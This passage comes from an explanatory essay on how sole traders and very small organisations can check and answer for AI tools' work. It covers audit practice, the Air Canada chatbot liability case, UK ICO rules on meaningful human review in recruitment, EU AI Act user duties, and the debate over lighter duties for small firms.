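The forums with the most useful replies also had the fewest replies per post. On legal forums, 66% of the human replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% on forums about AI tools. But Owens and colleagues give an average of 2.5 replies per post on the legal forums and 38.4 on the others. Those averages don't match the study's totals, so they are reliable only as a sign that the legal forums got fewer replies. An owner who posts a tax question might get one good answer or none.

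A professional, unlike a stranger online, takes on some responsibility for their advice. Owens and colleagues point out that a lawyer who gives bad advice may have to pay damages, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot bears the risk alone. An accountant protects owners less than they may expect, because a UK taxpayer still owes any tax the accountant missed. However, the taxpayer can avoid a penalty if they took reasonable care, for instance by giving the accountant complete information.

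### How auditors treat very small firms

Auditors have long dealt with businesses too small to divide their work. In a larger firm, the person who approves a payment shouldn't also record it and reconcile the bank account, so a mistake or theft has to get past at least two people. International Standard on Auditing 315, which covers how auditors assess a client's risks, allows them to treat close supervision by an owner-manager as a partial substitute for this separation. They must also consider that an owner-manager can more easily override the controls.

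When a person keeps the books, the owner typically approves payments herself, reads the bank statement before the bookkeeper does and compares each month's figures with what she expected. An outside accountant may also go through the books. The owner can do all of this if the bookkeeper is an AI, too. The bank statement and her own expectations give her something to compare with the AI's work.

These substitutes assume that the owner understands the books, and they offer little protection against her own mistakes. Small charities therefore often ask a trustee who doesn't handle the money to review the bank reconciliation. Two sole traders willing to share their accounts could spend an hour every quarter reviewing each other's reconciliations.

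Advice of this kind rests mainly on professional experience. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated, and finds smaller losses at organisations that used controls such as surprise audits. But those organisations also differ from others in many ways, so the controls may not be the reason for the smaller losses. And a control that exposes a dishonest employee may not catch a wrong tax category.

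### Harm that an apology can't repair

The engineer knows enough to answer an email about a yellow flame. A quick check of the AI's reply is still not enough, because the customer would suffer the consequences of anything she missed. The customer may not know that an AI wrote the reply, and so may have no reason to doubt it.

For messages like this, she shouldn't rely on a draft. When a danger word sets off the alert on her phone, she can ring the customer, tell them to turn off the boiler and give them the number of the gas emergency line. A call takes a few minutes and lets her ask whether anyone has a headache, which she couldn't learn by checking the AI's draft.

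A quick check offers the least protection when the person doing it lacks expertise. Suppose a volunteer without housing expertise runs a tenants' advice charity alone and uses AI to answer questions about eviction notices. If the AI gives the wrong deadline, a tenant could lose their home, and the volunteer could neither recognise the mistake nor reverse it. She should pass such questions to a qualified housing adviser and use the AI only for simpler jobs, such as listing the papers the tenant should bring.

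Referral has risks too, since a tenant with a hearing tomorrow may not be able to wait for an adviser. In that case, it may be better for the volunteer to help the tenant find the deadline on the notice and confirm it with the court than to send nothing. She should still tell the tenant that no qualified person has checked her answer.

### Who answers for the mistake?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

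In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why the customer, Moffatt, should have checked one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

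The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning didn't depend on the airline's size. A sole trader is more exposed than Air Canada in one respect, because she is personally liable for her business's debts and may have to pay a claim from her own savings.

Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a customer about a service can become part of the contract if the customer took it into account when deciding to buy. If the AI's email promises a five-year guarantee on the engineer's work, she may have to honour it. A court might release her from a price so low that the customer must have known it was a mistake, but a £200 discount on a boiler is unlikely to qualify.

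Careful checking would help the owner only in some disputes. Liability for negligence depends on whether she took reasonable care, so a record of her checks could help her defence. Checking wouldn't release her from a promise that had become part of the contract. She could try to recover what she had to pay from the AI's supplier, but suppliers' standard terms usually limit what they owe.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, also holds the user responsible. According to its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an organisation can't transfer its responsibility for personal information by letting an AI agent run its campaigns.

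### When UK law requires a real review

Most of what the engineer's AI produces is not a significant decision about a person, but it would be making one if she asked it to choose the best ten of 60 applicants for an apprenticeship.

UK data protection law has special rules for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on people and are made without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that these rules changed on 5 February 2026 from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives recruitment as an example of a significant effect and lists five things that make a person's involvement meaningful.

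| What ICO expects of the reviewer | How the engineer measures up |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Yes, if she does it before any applicant hears |
| Is able to influence the outcome | Yes |
| Has the discretion and authority to change the decision | Yes, since nobody can overrule her |
| Has suitable training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Doubtful |
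| Takes into account the relevant data and factors | Only if she reads the applications as well as the AI's ranking |

If the owner reads only the ten applications that the AI chose, nobody has considered the other 50. Reading five of the 50 wouldn't solve the problem, because the ICO regards occasional spot checks as insufficient when some decisions receive no check.

She would need five hours to read all 60 at five minutes each. She could shorten the list by setting a simple rule herself, such as requiring a full driving licence, and having software apply it. The ICO's draft treats such a rule as a human decision, and gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept.

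She could also let the AI decide, but she would then have to provide the legal safeguards herself. She would have to tell applicants about the decision, let them make their case and contest the result, and give them a human review if they asked for one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this later review, called human intervention, from human involvement, which takes place before a decision. Stricter conditions apply if the AI uses sensitive information such as health records, and equality law applies whichever method she chooses.

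The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. ICO planned to publish the final version in winter 2026 and still described it as forthcoming in mid-November. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). ICO will use evidence on AI agents for the same code, though its request for that evidence is not binding, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The five criteria could therefore change, but the legal test of meaningful human involvement is already in force.

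Larger employers seem to find this test hard to meet. More than 30 employers volunteered information for ICO's *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that many had believed a human was "in the loop". ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that ICO wrote to 16 organisations likely to be using automated decisions, and that all of them agreed to act on its recommendations.

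Those employers were volunteers, and ICO neither audited them nor reported what share fell short, so the findings don't give a failure rate. They do cast some doubt on official figures for how common automated decisions are, because firms that wrongly believe a human is involved would say they don't make any. ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a 2024 survey in which only 1% of UK businesses with digital data, and 10% of the large ones, reported automated decision-making.

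In the same assessment, the ICO acknowledges that smaller organisations in particular may struggle to adapt to the new definitions and expectations. It estimates that reading the guidance takes one person 3 hours and 10 minutes and costs £111. That excludes the cost of any changes the organisation then has to make, though the ICO attributes most of that cost to the law itself. The engineer could read 38 applications in that time. If she hires someone only once every few years, she would do better to read all 60 herself than to learn how to automate the decision lawfully.

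### What the EU asks of users

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who uses an AI system professionally, including sole traders. A heating engineer who uses AI to write quotes has few duties under the Act, but if the engineer used AI to filter job applications, that system would generally count as high-risk.

Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires users of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, users must tell those people. The engineer in Cork would have to assign oversight to herself, and although she has the authority, she may not have the training.

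She has longer to prepare than lawmakers first intended. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The 2024 text had set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

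The law firm Cobalt points out that the delay doesn't cover the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the 2024 text, someone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A one-person charity that publishes AI-written advice on flood defences would therefore need to either label the advice or genuinely review it.

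Small firms get some relief, but Article 26 has no exemption for them. The 2026 regulation requires firms to take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff understood it. This makes little difference to an owner without staff. Lower limits on fines matter more. The 2024 text caps fines for breaching the duties on users at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, and for small firms the lower figure applies. The engineer in Cork, with a turnover of €80,000, could be fined at most €2,400.

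### Should very small firms have lighter duties?

Supporters of lighter duties argue that small firms can't comply with rules written for large ones. ACT, a trade association, told policymakers that its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they softened the training duty, citing data that it placed an extra burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

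A duty that an owner can't meet may also fail to protect anyone. She might tick the boxes without doing the checks, as staff in some hospitals apparently did with surgical checklists, or use the AI without telling anyone. A sole trader gains little from writing an oversight policy that only she will read.

The opposing argument is that the harm to a person doesn't depend on the size of the organisation. A rejected applicant loses the same chance of a job whether the employer has one worker or 10,000. The ICO's impact assessment describes how the harm from a bad automated decision often falls on individuals instead of the organisation that made it, and this is equally true of small organisations. Staff numbers are also becoming a worse guide to how much harm a business can do. One person with an AI tool could screen thousands of tenants for landlords, which would once have required an office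 full of people.

The strongest reason to place more of the burden on suppliers is that they can do some of the work once for all their customers. If testing a recruitment tool for bias and explaining its limits takes 400 hours, a supplier with 10,000 customers spends 2.4 minutes per customer. A sole trader would need the full 400 hours, and probably lacks the data and skills to do the work at all. Regulators can also reach more users by auditing suppliers. In 2024 the ICO audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations.

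Suppliers can't do everything, however. They may raise prices or stop serving small customers, and an owner can't easily judge whether their assurances are true. Suppliers also don't control how she uses the tool. For example, recruitment software could block a rejection until she had opened the application, but it couldn't make her read it.

There is a much stronger case for reducing a very small organisation's paperwork than for reducing its duties to the people its AI affects. A sole trader could reasonably skip the written policy and rely on the supplier's bias tests. She can still tell an applicant that an AI ranked the applications, reread his if he objects, and change her decision. If she doesn't have time to do that for 60 applicants, she has a good reason not to let the AI reject them.
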